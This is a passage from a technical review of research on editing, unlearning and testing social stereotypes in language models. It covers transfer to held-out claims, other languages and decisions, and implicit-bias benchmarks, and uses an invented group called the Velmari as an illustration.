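| SERAC | 99% | 98% | 3% |

The last test is strict, since each of three paraphrases has to beat each of three others, and an edit fails if any of the nine comparisons goes wrong. Even so, a model that ranked the six sentences at random would pass 5% of the time, and none of these methods did better than that. The edits made one sentence much more probable but did little for others with the same meaning.

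Yan and colleagues also made edits one after another, as a developer would when users keep reporting biased outputs. After hundreds of edits, the success rate on previously edited pairs fell to about 40% for every method except SERAC, which stayed near 100%. Stereotypes are harder to edit than facts partly because the new text is longer. A factual edit usually inserts one or two words, while these edits had to change the probability of about ten tokens, most of them unrelated to the bias. When the researchers limited the edits to informative words that differed between the two sentences, fine-tuning's success rate after all 929 edits was 71% instead of 40%, but the paraphrase score rose only from 1% to 3%.

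### Other claims about the same group

Makovska and colleagues provide the best evidence that unlearning can affect claims the training left out. They turned 120 stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and internally displaced people into a benchmark of 1,007 sets of three sentences, in Ukrainian and English. In each language they used 654 sets for training, 152 for development and 201 for testing. They kept all versions of a claim in the same split, so no test claim or paraphrase of it appeared in training.

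The researchers compared two unlearning methods, BiasUnlearn and weighted gradient ascent, on six models with 8 billion to 27 billion weights. Both methods make stereotypes less likely, and BiasUnlearn also trains the model on counter-stereotypes. Both include a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on everyday sentences about the stereotyped group close to what they were before unlearning. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each combination of model, method, group and language, 48 in all.

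The stereotype score on held-out claims fell in 46 of the 48 adapters, and in 35 of them the fall was too large to explain by chance. BiasUnlearn lowered the score by an average of 22 points and weighted gradient ascent by 12, but the results varied widely.

| Model, group and language | Before | After BiasUnlearn | After weighted gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, veterans, Ukrainian | 77.5 | 26.6 | 58.1 |
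| Gemma 3 12B, displaced people, Ukrainian | 75.9 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
| MamayLM 12B, veterans, Ukrainian | 68.7 | 22.9 | 35.0 |
| MamayLM 27B, displaced people, Ukrainian | 54.3 | 16.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, displaced people, English | 60.9 | 25.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, displaced people, Ukrainian | 41.1 | 27.3 | 39.9 |

A lower score is better only down to 50, and in 35 of the 48 adapters (not all the same 35 as above) the score ended further from 50 than it began. On average, scores ended 11 points further from 50 with BiasUnlearn and about 2 points further with weighted gradient ascent. Before the training, MamayLM 27B only slightly preferred stereotypes about displaced people, but afterwards it preferred the counter-stereotype in five cases out of six. Liu and colleagues' design for BiasUnlearn includes steps to prevent such a reversal. Makovska and colleagues treat the overshoot as an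 open question and don't count it as a success.

The effects spread to held-out claims. At least for these models and this score, that is evidence against both the sum account and the idea that the stereotypes are separate associations. This spread fits the common-source account, but the common source doesn't have to be an attitude.

Alternatively, a model trained on hundreds of counter-stereotypes may simply learn which phrases tend to follow the word "veterans". Many of the counter-stereotypes follow a formula, in which some trait "varies from person to person" or "should be assessed individually". Learning this formula would make held-out counter-stereotypes more likely too, whatever they were about. Comparing veterans with "people" would not remove this effect, because the training sentences tied the formula to veterans.

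Wording explains the results for weighted gradient ascent less easily, since that method works mainly by making stereotypes less likely. The method might still have taught the models to avoid any blunt generalization about the group, including true ones. Testing the models on true generalizations, such as "many Velmari work in shipping" in the invented case, would help settle this. The benchmark's everyday sentences, such as those about veterans watching the rain, don't help because they don't generalize about the group.

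Three features of the experiment also limit what it can show.

- The test sentences come from only seven clusters of related claims for each group, so one unusual cluster can change a score a lot.
- The published scores cover held-out claims but not trained ones, which makes it impossible to calculate a transfer ratio.
- There was no adapter trained on neutral sentences about the groups. Some of the change may therefore come from further training of any kind.

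Nobody seems to have run the cleaner version of this experiment, in which researchers would make a model hostile to one group, correct some of the hostile claims, and test the rest. Researchers can't tell how stereotypes absorbed from the internet were connected, but in this experiment they would know exactly which claims the model had learned and from what text. They could teach one copy of the model twenty unconnected claims and another copy twenty claims that all express the same contempt, then apply the same five corrections to both. If the corrections spread to the other fifteen claims only in the second copy, that would be good evidence of a shared source.

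### Other groups and other kinds of bias

Makovska and colleagues tested each adapter only on the group it was trained on, so their results can't show whether a model that unlearned stereotypes about displaced people also became less negative about veterans, or about everybody.

Yan and colleagues tested whether editing one kind of bias also changes others, and the effect at first appears large. They edited pairs about one of StereoSet's four topics, then tested pairs about all four. After ROME had edited the 44 pairs about religion, the model reversed its preference in 36% of the religion pairs, 35% of the race pairs, 34% of the gender pairs and 39% of the profession pairs. Yan and colleagues take such figures as a sign that edits can generalize to biases they didn't target.

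Damage to the model may explain much of this. The test included only sentence pairs in which the original model favoured the stereotype, so a model that had lost the ability to rank sentences would reverse its preference in half of them by chance. After editing with ROME, accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. That drop may reflect longer runs of edits than the 44 about religion, but answers to unrelated factual prompts had already become much less stable after about 32 edits.

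Results from a gentler version of fine-tuning suggest that some of the spread to other topics is real. This version limited how far any single weight could move, and it barely changed accuracy on WinoGrande. With this method, the religion edits reversed 11% of the religion pairs, 7% of the gender pairs and only 2% of the race and profession pairs. Edits to the 393 race pairs reversed only 25% of those pairs, but they also reversed 22% of the profession pairs and 16% of the gender pairs.

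Damage could also explain a result on CrowS-Pairs, another set of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, where 50 is again the target. LLaMA 2 scored 66.9 before editing and 47.5 after editing with ROME. The edited score is close to the target, but a model that ranked sentences at random would also score about 50.

Chand and colleagues examined the opposite danger, that reducing one bias makes others worse. They aimed four techniques at one StereoSet topic at a time, in ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, and then measured all four topics. BiasEdit uses small editor networks to change the weights, another technique puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes before the text, and the other two alter the model's activations while it runs. ICAT on the targeted topic improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. On the other topics, it became significantly worse in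 31.5% of the measurements.

ICAT falls when a model becomes less fluent as well as when it becomes more biased, so these percentages don't show how often prejudice increased. When the researchers plotted the stereotype score alone, they did find many cases in which it fell on the targeted topic and rose on another. But only a quarter of the experiments changed the model's weights, so the overall figures are weak evidence about editing.

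BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score on the targeted topic in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other techniques. Any fall counted as a success, including one from 50 to 30. BiasEdit's effects also varied far more than the other techniques' effects. It produced the three largest beneficial side effects on untargeted topics, but in one of those cases the language modelling score dropped by more than 20%, so the apparent improvement may reflect damage to the model.

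Both the best and the worst side effects were on religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that models' representations of religion are closely entangled with those of race and gender. They also mention that the cause could be the small number of StereoSet items about religion. They used 78, compared with 976 about race, so a single reversed item moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Their study is good evidence that the side effects of targeted debiasing are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that removing one prejudice creates another.

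Liu and colleagues got cleaner results by training on all four topics at once. BiasUnlearn lowered the overall StereoSet stereotype score from 67.7 to 51.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 65.2 to 49.9 in Mistral 7B. They trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, but the split was not designed to keep related claims on the same side, so some test items may closely resemble training items.

Their results on CrowS-Pairs are more informative about whether the correction spreads, because the model was not trained on any of that dataset. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender. Liu and colleagues point out that StereoSet divides race by nationality while CrowS-Pairs divides it by skin colour, so the correction seems to have reached groups not named in the training data.

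Damage to the models is an unlikely explanation here, because the language modelling score fell by at most 1.4 points across the four models tested. BiasEdit, run for comparison, lowered the score by 13.6 points in Mistral 7B and 26.1 in Llama 3 8B. Those BiasEdit figures come from the developers of a rival method, but Chand and colleagues also found that BiasEdit had large and erratic side effects.

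Liu and colleagues then added the weight changes learned in the base models to instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Without further debiasing, the score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 in Llama and from 65.2 to 53.6 in Mistral. They conclude that stereotypes become fixed during original training and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove them. This fits the idea that the stereotypes depend on some of the same weights in both versions, though those weights could encode a way of phrasing things as easily as an attitude.

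### Other languages

A model's stereotypes can differ sharply between languages. Before any unlearning, Gemma 3 12B favoured stereotypes about displaced people in 74% of the Ukrainian items that Makovska and colleagues wrote, but in 51% of the same items in English. Llama 3.1 8B favoured them more often in English (69%) than in Ukrainian (36%).

A developer who tested Gemma only in English would see nothing to correct. If one general attitude towards displaced people produced the answers in both languages, the scores should be more alike. Each model may have learned much of what it associates with the group separately in each language, from text written by different people about different events. A Ukrainian newspaper and an American one would describe displaced people differently.

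Translation may explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra translated the English items, and no human reviewer had checked them when the results appeared. The researchers tested each adapter only in the language it was trained in, so their experiment doesn't show whether a correction made in Ukrainian carries over to English. A developer who corrects claims about the Velmari in one language would be safer assuming that the others need separate tests.

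### Answers to questions

A lower stereotype score means that some sentences have become less likely, but a change in how the model treats people matters more. Makovska and colleagues tested each of the 48 adapters on 120 multiple-choice questions about its group, in the language it was trained in, and found almost no change.

When a question's text didn't say who had caused a problem, such as broken furniture, accuracy changed by no more than 6 percentage points in 46 of the 48 adapters. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, changed by no more than 0.07. When the text did identify the person, the models still answered correctly almost every time, so the unlearning had not simply taught them to avoid blaming displaced people or veterans.

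Both exceptions were adapters trained on Llama 3.1 8B with Ukrainian material about veterans. The original model gave the correct "not enough information" answer 33% of the time. BiasUnlearn raised this to 48% and weighted gradient ascent to 61%.

Models that nearly always decline to name anyone leave little room for improvement, so the researchers also removed the "not enough information" option and made the models choose. This table compares those choices with the stereotype score on held-out claims after BiasUnlearn.

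| Model, group and language | Stereotype score, before and after | Stereotyped choices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, veterans, Ukrainian | 77.5 → 26.6 | 40.9% → 45.1% |
| MamayLM 27B, displaced people, Ukrainian | 54.3 → 16.4 | 45.8% → 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, displaced people, English | 60.9 → 25.1 | 63.6% → 61.9% |

Across all 48 adapters, the share of stereotyped choices changed by at most 6 points. For Gemma, it rose slightly while the stereotype score fell by 51 points. The two measures conflicted from the start, since Gemma favoured stereotyped sentences about veterans but usually chose against the stereotype when forced to pick a person.

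This is a serious problem for the claim that unlearning changed an orientation. Many of the questions probably concerned stereotypes that the adapters had been trained on, so even a correction limited to those claims might have affected the answers. An orientation should affect how a model treats people as well as the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and here only the probabilities changed.

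These results don't show that a hostile orientation survived. Before the unlearning, the models in most cases chose the stereotyped person less than half the time, so there may have been little hostility of this kind to remove. The change may also not have carried over fully from one format to another, since the adapters were trained on single sentences and the questions were chat messages with lettered options.

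Liu and colleagues report a better result on BBQ, the English benchmark that supplied the format for these questions. After BiasUnlearn, the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave clearly less biased answers. Bias remained much higher when the text didn't contain the answer than when it did. BBQ and StereoSet both cover common topics such as gender and race, so BBQ's questions may have been closer to the training material. The models also started with more bias on some topics, which left more to remove.

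### Decisions about people

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether unlearning stereotypes makes a model's later decisions fairer. Several earlier studies had found little connection between the associations in a model and how fairly it behaves in use. Others had found a closer connection, especially when developers adapted the model with prompts instead of further training.

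Their method, FACU, trains a model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Its loss has four parts:

loss = −λ₁L(stereotyped answer) + λ₂L(opposite answer) + λ₃(pₛ − pₒ)² + λ₄KL

- L is the ordinary training loss on an answer. The minus sign makes the stereotyped answer less likely, while the next term makes the opposite answer more likely.
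- pₛ and pₒ are the probabilities of the two answers. Squaring the difference penalizes a preference in either direction.
- The KL term keeps the model's predictions on neutral questions close to those of the original model.
- Each λ sets how much its term counts.

The squared term prevents the overshoot that occurred in the Ukrainian experiments. Without it, the probability Gemma 2 gave the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to almost zero, and Phi-3 Mini's fell from 71% to under 1%. With the term, both ended near 50%. The training covered only money and gender, but the models also became less biased on gender questions from BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which include names and pronouns that were not in the training data.

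The researchers then used the models to make predictions from three standard datasets: ACS Employment, German Credit, and Adult, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They turned each record into a short text giving details such as the person's age, sex and occupation. In one set-up, they fine-tuned the language model to answer yes or no. In the other, they kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on its activations.

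The results below are for fine-tuned models on the Adult dataset. Each figure is a gap between women and men, so zero would mean equal treatment by that measure.

| Model | Probability of the two answers in the money questions | Rate of "high income" predictions | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
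| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

FACU removed 85% to 93% of the gap in answers to the money questions. It improved the fairness of the model's decisions much less, removing only 2% to 3% of the gap in predicted incomes and 7% to 11% of the gap in error rates.

Results on the other datasets varied more. For employment, with the weights fixed, FACU narrowed the gap in predictions by 15% to 24%. For credit, where there was much less data, the gap fell from 0.138 to 0.070 for fine-tuned Phi but rose from 0.050 to 0.118 for fine-tuned Llama. Across all the results, Arzaghi and colleagues found significant improvements in the gaps in prediction rates and error rates, but not in the gap in accuracy. Their test counts how often a gap narrowed, not by how much, so it can detect a consistent improvement even if it is small.

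The small effect on income predictions doesn't necessarily mean that the models kept their prejudice. A logistic regression trained on the same records, without a language model, had a gap of 0.326. That gap must come from the records, which contain more high earners among the men. A model trained to predict these incomes accurately will learn that pattern regardless of any stereotypes about women it had learned before.

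Correcting the records as well as the model helped in some cases. The researchers added a copy of every training record with the person's sex reversed, so that sex no longer predicted the outcome. For employment, again with the weights fixed, the added copies alone reduced Llama's gap from 0.084 to 0.080, and FACU alone reduced it to 0.071. Together they reduced it to 0.014, and the pattern was the same for the other two models. With fine-tuning instead, the combination did no better than FACU alone on this measure.

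The same difficulty would arise with the Velmari. Suppose a developer corrects a model's claims about Velmari tenants, and a letting agency then fine-tunes the model on its own past decisions. If the agency's staff turned down most Velmari applicants, the model will learn to do the same, and a test of its decisions can't show whether the correction failed or the model relearned the prejudice from the agency's records.

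## Testing for bias that a model does not state

A model trained on a letting agency's records can learn to reject Velmari applicants, regardless of which false beliefs a developer corrected beforehand. Tests for unstated bias avoid this problem because they use the model without further training. They also don't ask the model for its opinion of a group. A tester may instead ask which words go with which names, which of two candidates should get which job, or who in a short story probably caused the trouble. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of this work, sorts the tests into word association, writing tasks and decisions.

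Unlike most experiments on edited facts, these tests directly concern social groups. But the researchers did not correct specific claims and then check what bias remained. When they compared a model before and after a correction, the correction was usually alignment training, which teaches a model more generally to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

### Pairing words with groups

Psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to find associations that people don't report. Participants sort words with two keys, and many respond faster when words for a marginalized group share a key with negative words than when they share one with positive words. This happens even among people who hold egalitarian views.

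A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, had models pair words instead. The prompt gives two groups, or a first name typical of each, and a shuffled list of words. The model has to write one of the two names after every word. The score is

score = a/(a + b) + d/(c + d) − 1

In a test that pairs "girl" and "boy" with school subjects, the letters stand for these counts:

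- a is the number of humanities subjects the model gives to "girl", and b is the number of sciences it gives to "girl".
- c is the number of humanities subjects it gives to "boy", and d is the number of sciences it gives to "boy".

A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype for every word, −1 means that it reversed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no lean. In one response, GPT-4 assigned English, humanities, music, arts, literature, biology and chemistry to "girl", and physics, astronomy, engineering, math, geology, philosophy and history to "boy". So a and d are 5, b and c are 2, and the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A model that assigned seven subjects to each word at random would score at least that high about one time in seven, so a single response is weak evidence of bias. Bai and colleagues averaged over many prompts and shuffled the words each time.

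In spring 2024, researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They report consistent bias on 19 of them, and the bias was strongest for race. Contrary to the stereotype, the models favoured gay people. In one list, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". Yet on BBQ, a bias benchmark, it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions whose text didn't contain the answer.

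The bias depended on which words were used for the group. The models linked negative words more strongly with "black" and "dark" than with African or Arab names, and they showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names.

### Choosing between two people

Bai and colleagues built a second test based on decisions. The model writes short profiles of two people from different groups, then assigns each person one of two roles. For example, GPT-4 described a White and a Black job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. The score is the share of decisions in which the model gives the worse role to the person from the marginalized group, so 0.5 means the model favors neither group.

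GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. The average over all models and topics was also above 0.5, though the bias was weaker than in the word test. The models refused about a fifth of the tasks. The stakes of the tasks varied a lot. In one task, which is almost the same as the word test, the model chooses which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful".

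GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no than when it had to compare two people. It approved of a female student taking science 91% of the time, close to the 100% for humanities. A tester who asked about Velmari tenants one at a time might therefore miss a prejudice. But a forced comparison can also exaggerate a prejudice, because a model that rates two candidates almost equally still has to give one of them the worse job.

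The researchers tested whether GPT-4's word associations predict its decisions by giving it both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. If half of the decisions were biased at a score of 0, 73% would be biased at a score of 1. But GPT-4 made its decision just after writing a list that paired one group with the bad words, so it may have been continuing the pattern. Running the two tasks in separate conversations would be a stronger test.

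### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested models for bias without naming any group. They gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, then had the models describe or judge the speaker. For each adjective, they divided its probability after the African American English text by its probability after the Standard American English text, then took the logarithm. A positive value means that the model associates the adjective more with the speaker of African American English.

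The models described these speakers with more negative adjectives than they used when asked directly about Black people. They also matched the speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Training on human feedback improved the models' statements about Black people but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

This is closer to an orientation than a word list is, because the same cue affected judgements of character, employment and crime. The models were no newer than GPT-4, so the results describe an earlier generation. The design would still work for testing whether a correction changes how a model responds to indirect cues, such as a letter to the landlord in Velmari dialect.

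### Simulated people and their choices

Many groups have no dialect that a model would recognize. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) therefore used invented characters. The model receives a gender, a race or a political ideology, writes a character with a name, background and personality, and then makes a decision as that character. One character, a 42-year-old mother named Clara, receives a flood warning and must choose whether to leave home. Others decide whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a damaging article about a political opponent, or whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

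Li and colleagues generated 100 characters for each attribute and scenario. The score is the highest rate at which any group makes a given choice minus the lowest. If 90 of the women, 80 of the non-binary characters and 60 of the men evacuate, the score is 0.30. The score can't be negative, so chance alone usually makes it positive. They therefore simulated groups with identical rates and counted a disparity only if it exceeded 95% of the simulated ones.

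The researchers found disparities between groups in nearly all the simulations across six models, the newest of which were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. More advanced models showed larger disparities, even though they gave less biased answers when the researchers asked directly which group was most likely to make a given choice. The disparities were in the same direction as those that field studies have found among real people, but much larger.

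That last result suggests caricature more than hostility. A model that portrays men as reluctant to evacuate may have learned a real difference and exaggerated it. The instructions for writing the character also include a question about how likely the person would be to evacuate, so the model can write the stereotype into the character before the character makes any decision. The test measures how a model portrays a group, and it would be a sign of prejudice if the model's Velmari characters kept stealing, but unclear what it meant if they kept choosing plumbing.

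### Why alignment training might raise unstated bias

All these researchers found models that showed less bias in their direct answers than in their indirect ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tried to explain the gap using Llama 3, which Meta released both with and without alignment training. The two versions share the same original training, so differences between them should come from alignment.

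The 9,232 prompts came in matched pairs. In the indirect version, the model had to assign "black" and "white" to words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the direct version, it had to rate how far it agreed that black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet". The words covered positive and negative traits, guilt and innocence, and weapons and harmless objects. An unbiased model should agree with close to 0% of the hostile pairings in the direct version and produce them 50% of the time in the indirect version.

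In the 70-billion-weight model, alignment training cut agreement with the hostile pairings from 49.6% to 8.1%, while the rate at which the model produced them rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The aligned model produced these pairings 93.6% of the time when the prompt specified colours, about as often as without that hint, but only 38.5% of the time when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead.

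This pattern suggested that the aligned model read "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt pointed to people. To check, Sun and colleagues turned to the 8-billion-weight model and looked at its activations. They copied the activations for "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the probability of each answer changed and calculated

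race-blind score = rise in "colour" − rise in "race"

In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for the ordinary pairing prompts, nearly the same as the 0.189 for prompts that specified colours. For prompts that used names, it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the prompt made it plain. In the version without alignment training, the score for the ordinary prompts was −0.022, which means the colour and race readings were about equally available.

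Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes a model cautious when it represents race. If the model represents only colour, nothing triggers that caution, and the old association between black and bad things determines the answer. Their remedy is therefore to strengthen the model's representation of race, whereas unlearning would weaken it.

They tried this in two ways. First, they recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. Hostile pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18. Second, they fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous questions with answers that treated black and white as races. One answer described how employees of different races experience workplace policies. The table shows the results for adapters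 on the first 20 layers and on the last 12.

| Llama 3 8B, aligned | Hostile pairings produced | Hostile pairings endorsed | Biased answers on BBQ | Responses without a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early layers fine-tuned | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late layers fine-tuned | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

These experiments are good evidence that reading the words as races changes how the model pairs them, but weaker evidence that alignment increased a prejudice. The contrast between good direct answers and bad indirect ones appeared in the larger model, but the experiments with copied activations and both remedies used the smaller one, which still endorsed most of the hostile pairings after alignment.

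The model without alignment training may also have been worse at the tasks. Its 49.6% agreement is what random answers would produce, and random answers would also pull its pairing rate towards 50%. Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could come from the aligned model following the instructions more consistently.

The names matter most for the question of orientation. The aligned model linked the Black names with bad things 38.5% of the time, which is less often than chance. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a sensible standard for what readers might find offensive, but a model that pairs "black" with "revolver" while representing black as a colour does not clearly show bias against any person.

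The proposed mechanism could still matter for a correction. If unlearning weakened a model's representation of who is Velmari, and with it the model's caution towards claims about them, the model might not recognize that a story with a few Velmari details is about a Velmari person. It might then rely on whatever it associates with those details.

### Hints in place of labels

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests this kind of hint without relying on words for colours. It rewrites BBQ questions so that the text never names a group. "An old man" becomes "Person A", who has wrinkles, and a Muslim becomes a person who prays namaz. The researchers drew 140 such cues from a database of common associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each cue brought to mind. They kept the 60 cues on which people largely agreed. None of the race cues passed,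 so the benchmark covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status.

For questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, the score is

bias = (1 − u)(2s − 1)

Here u is the share of "unknown" answers, and s is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time and follows the stereotype in 75% of its other answers, its bias is (1 − 0.4) × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 0.30.

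| Model | "Unknown" answers, group stated → hinted | Bias, group stated → hinted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 87% → 27% | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% → 68% | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% → 76% | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% → 42% | 0.12 → 0.09 |

The eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had 4 billion to 120 billion weights. All eight were more biased when the group was only hinted at than when it was labelled. The three closed models scored close to zero overall, and two of them scored slightly lower with hints than with labels. So the 2024 finding that unstated bias pervades even the best-behaved models doesn't hold for every newer model on this test. But the closed models are small versions from their companies' ranges, and they answered only a sample of 600 questions to limit cost. Claude and Gemini also still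 had some bias about caste, scoring 0.23 and 0.15 respectively.

Much of the increase in the open-weight models' bias scores may come from the models naming somebody more often instead of answering "unknown". Suppose 70% of the answers that named somebody followed the stereotype, whether the text stated the group or hinted at it. A fall in "unknown" answers from 87% to 27% would then raise the bias score from 0.05 to 0.29, even though the stereotype was no stronger. On that reading, alignment training taught the models to answer "unknown" when the text states the group, but left the underlying preference about the same. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, named somebody in more than half of the hinted questions, but followed the stereotype only slightly more often than not.

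The cues themselves affected the answers. When Vedula and colleagues replaced them with details such as a blue pen, the open-weight models went back to answering "unknown" at least 93% of the time. But a blue pen is uninformative, and a model might stop answering "unknown" whenever the text includes a detail that seems informative. A personal detail that isn't linked to any group, such as keeping a diary, would be a better control.

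When the text specified who was responsible, the open-weight models were right 93% to 98% of the time and their average bias was only 0.03. So the models mostly used stereotypes to fill in missing information and rarely to contradict the text. But many real decisions involve incomplete evidence, and a letting agent who suspects Velmari tenants only when there is no evidence still treats them unfairly.

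The bias also varied sharply between types of group. In the open-weight models it averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for socioeconomic status, 0.30 for age and 0.11 for religion. Five worked examples in the prompt lowered the overall average from 0.31 to 0.06, but the average for caste was still 0.23. Those examples came from the benchmark and raised correct "unknown" answers to 89%, so they may have taught the models little more than when to decline. Because the bias differs so much between groups, a correction that works for gender, which researchers have studied most, may not work for other groups.

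### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and colleagues' word test with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown the most consistent bias, with 50 runs for each.

| Models | Average association score without reasoning | With reasoning |
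|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI result comes from comparing two different models, so other differences between them may contribute to it. The Llama model has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones prompted it to think step by step instead.

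Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general. To test this, they used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. For example, "cause" tends to come before words like "damage", while "restore" tends to come before words like "peace". The models paired words like "cause" with negative terms and words like "restore" with positive terms, and reasoning did not reduce the effect. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings in the values the model learned in alignment training, and that these values do not apply to the word "cause".

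The results for individual stereotypes fit this. Reasoning reduced the link between race and guilt most, while the score for skin tone barely changed. "Dark" and "light" have many meanings that don't concern people, so reasoning about them may not make a model more careful.

Lower bias scores with reasoning are useful to a developer, but they don't show that the association is gone. Claude's weights were the same in both conditions, and the bias returned whenever reasoning was off. A correction that appears only while the model reasons is more like an instruction in the prompt than a changed orientation. It may also fail in products that turn reasoning off to save time or money.

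### Giving the model a kinder personality

A prompt that makes a model more agreeable might also make it fairer. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (Feng, Fang and Evans, 2026) tested this in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers told each model to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness or honesty. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire convincingly matched their assigned traits. The researchers then measured bias in three ways.

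On BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, no personality reliably lowered the bias, and some raised it. Acting as someone low in honesty and humility raised Llama's bias score to the maximum on questions about physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

For open-ended writing, Feng and colleagues had the models continue sentences about people from different groups, and scored how positive the continuations were. They measured both the overall tone and the gap between groups. Suppose a model's texts about the Velmari average 0.2 and its texts about the majority average 0.5. A cheerful personality might raise these to 0.4 and 0.7. The model would sound more positive about the Velmari, but the gap would still be 0.3. In the study, personalities often changed the tone, but in most of the 144 comparisons the gap between groups did not measurably change. In GPT-4o-mini,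 some personalities narrowed the gap between races, while others widened the gap between religions.

On the word test, the three models began with average scores of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. Most personalities did not change the scores, and the largest single drop was 0.43. Feng and colleagues interpret this inconsistently, writing in one place that scores so close to the maximum had ample room to fall and in another that they had no room to move.

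The researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer, so the scores could have fallen only if those answers changed. If a personality had lowered the probability of pairing "black" with a bad word from 99% to 60%, the model would still have made that pairing and its score would have stayed the same. Measuring the probabilities would show whether the association had weakened. The study is therefore good evidence that a friendlier tone can mislead testers, but weaker evidence that prompts leave associations unchanged.

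### Looking for bias in activations

Probabilities are still outputs, and some associations may show only inside the model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked inside three fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, for bias about who is competent at a job.

They first collected sentences in which a user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") or a beginner. They averaged the model's activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for expertise. A user's expertise score is how far the activations lie along this direction at the end of the prompt:

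expertise score = h · e / |e|

Here h is the list of activations, e is the direction, and |e| is its length. As a made-up example, if h is (3, 4) and e is (2, 0), the score is 6/2, or 3.

The researchers then checked that the direction affects what the models do. Pushing activations along it made the models' answers to career questions more complex, and pushing activations the other way made the answers simpler. The score was also higher when the user claimed a relevant profession than when the user claimed an irrelevant one.

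Next they added one detail to each question, such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income", and measured both the expertise score and the reading level of the answer. These details changed the expertise score more than the reading level. Adding a relevant profession narrowed the differences in some models, but often widened them in the larger Gemma. Socioeconomic status was the exception, because it also affected the visible answers.

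The models also scored fictional applicants for an IT job, whose names suggested their gender and race. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although activations differed along the directions that influence hiring. In the smaller Gemma, pushing activations towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them away lowered it to 25%. So a difference along this direction could affect a decision if it were large enough, or if the prompt brought the model closer to changing its answer. Realistic details about an employer might do the latter.

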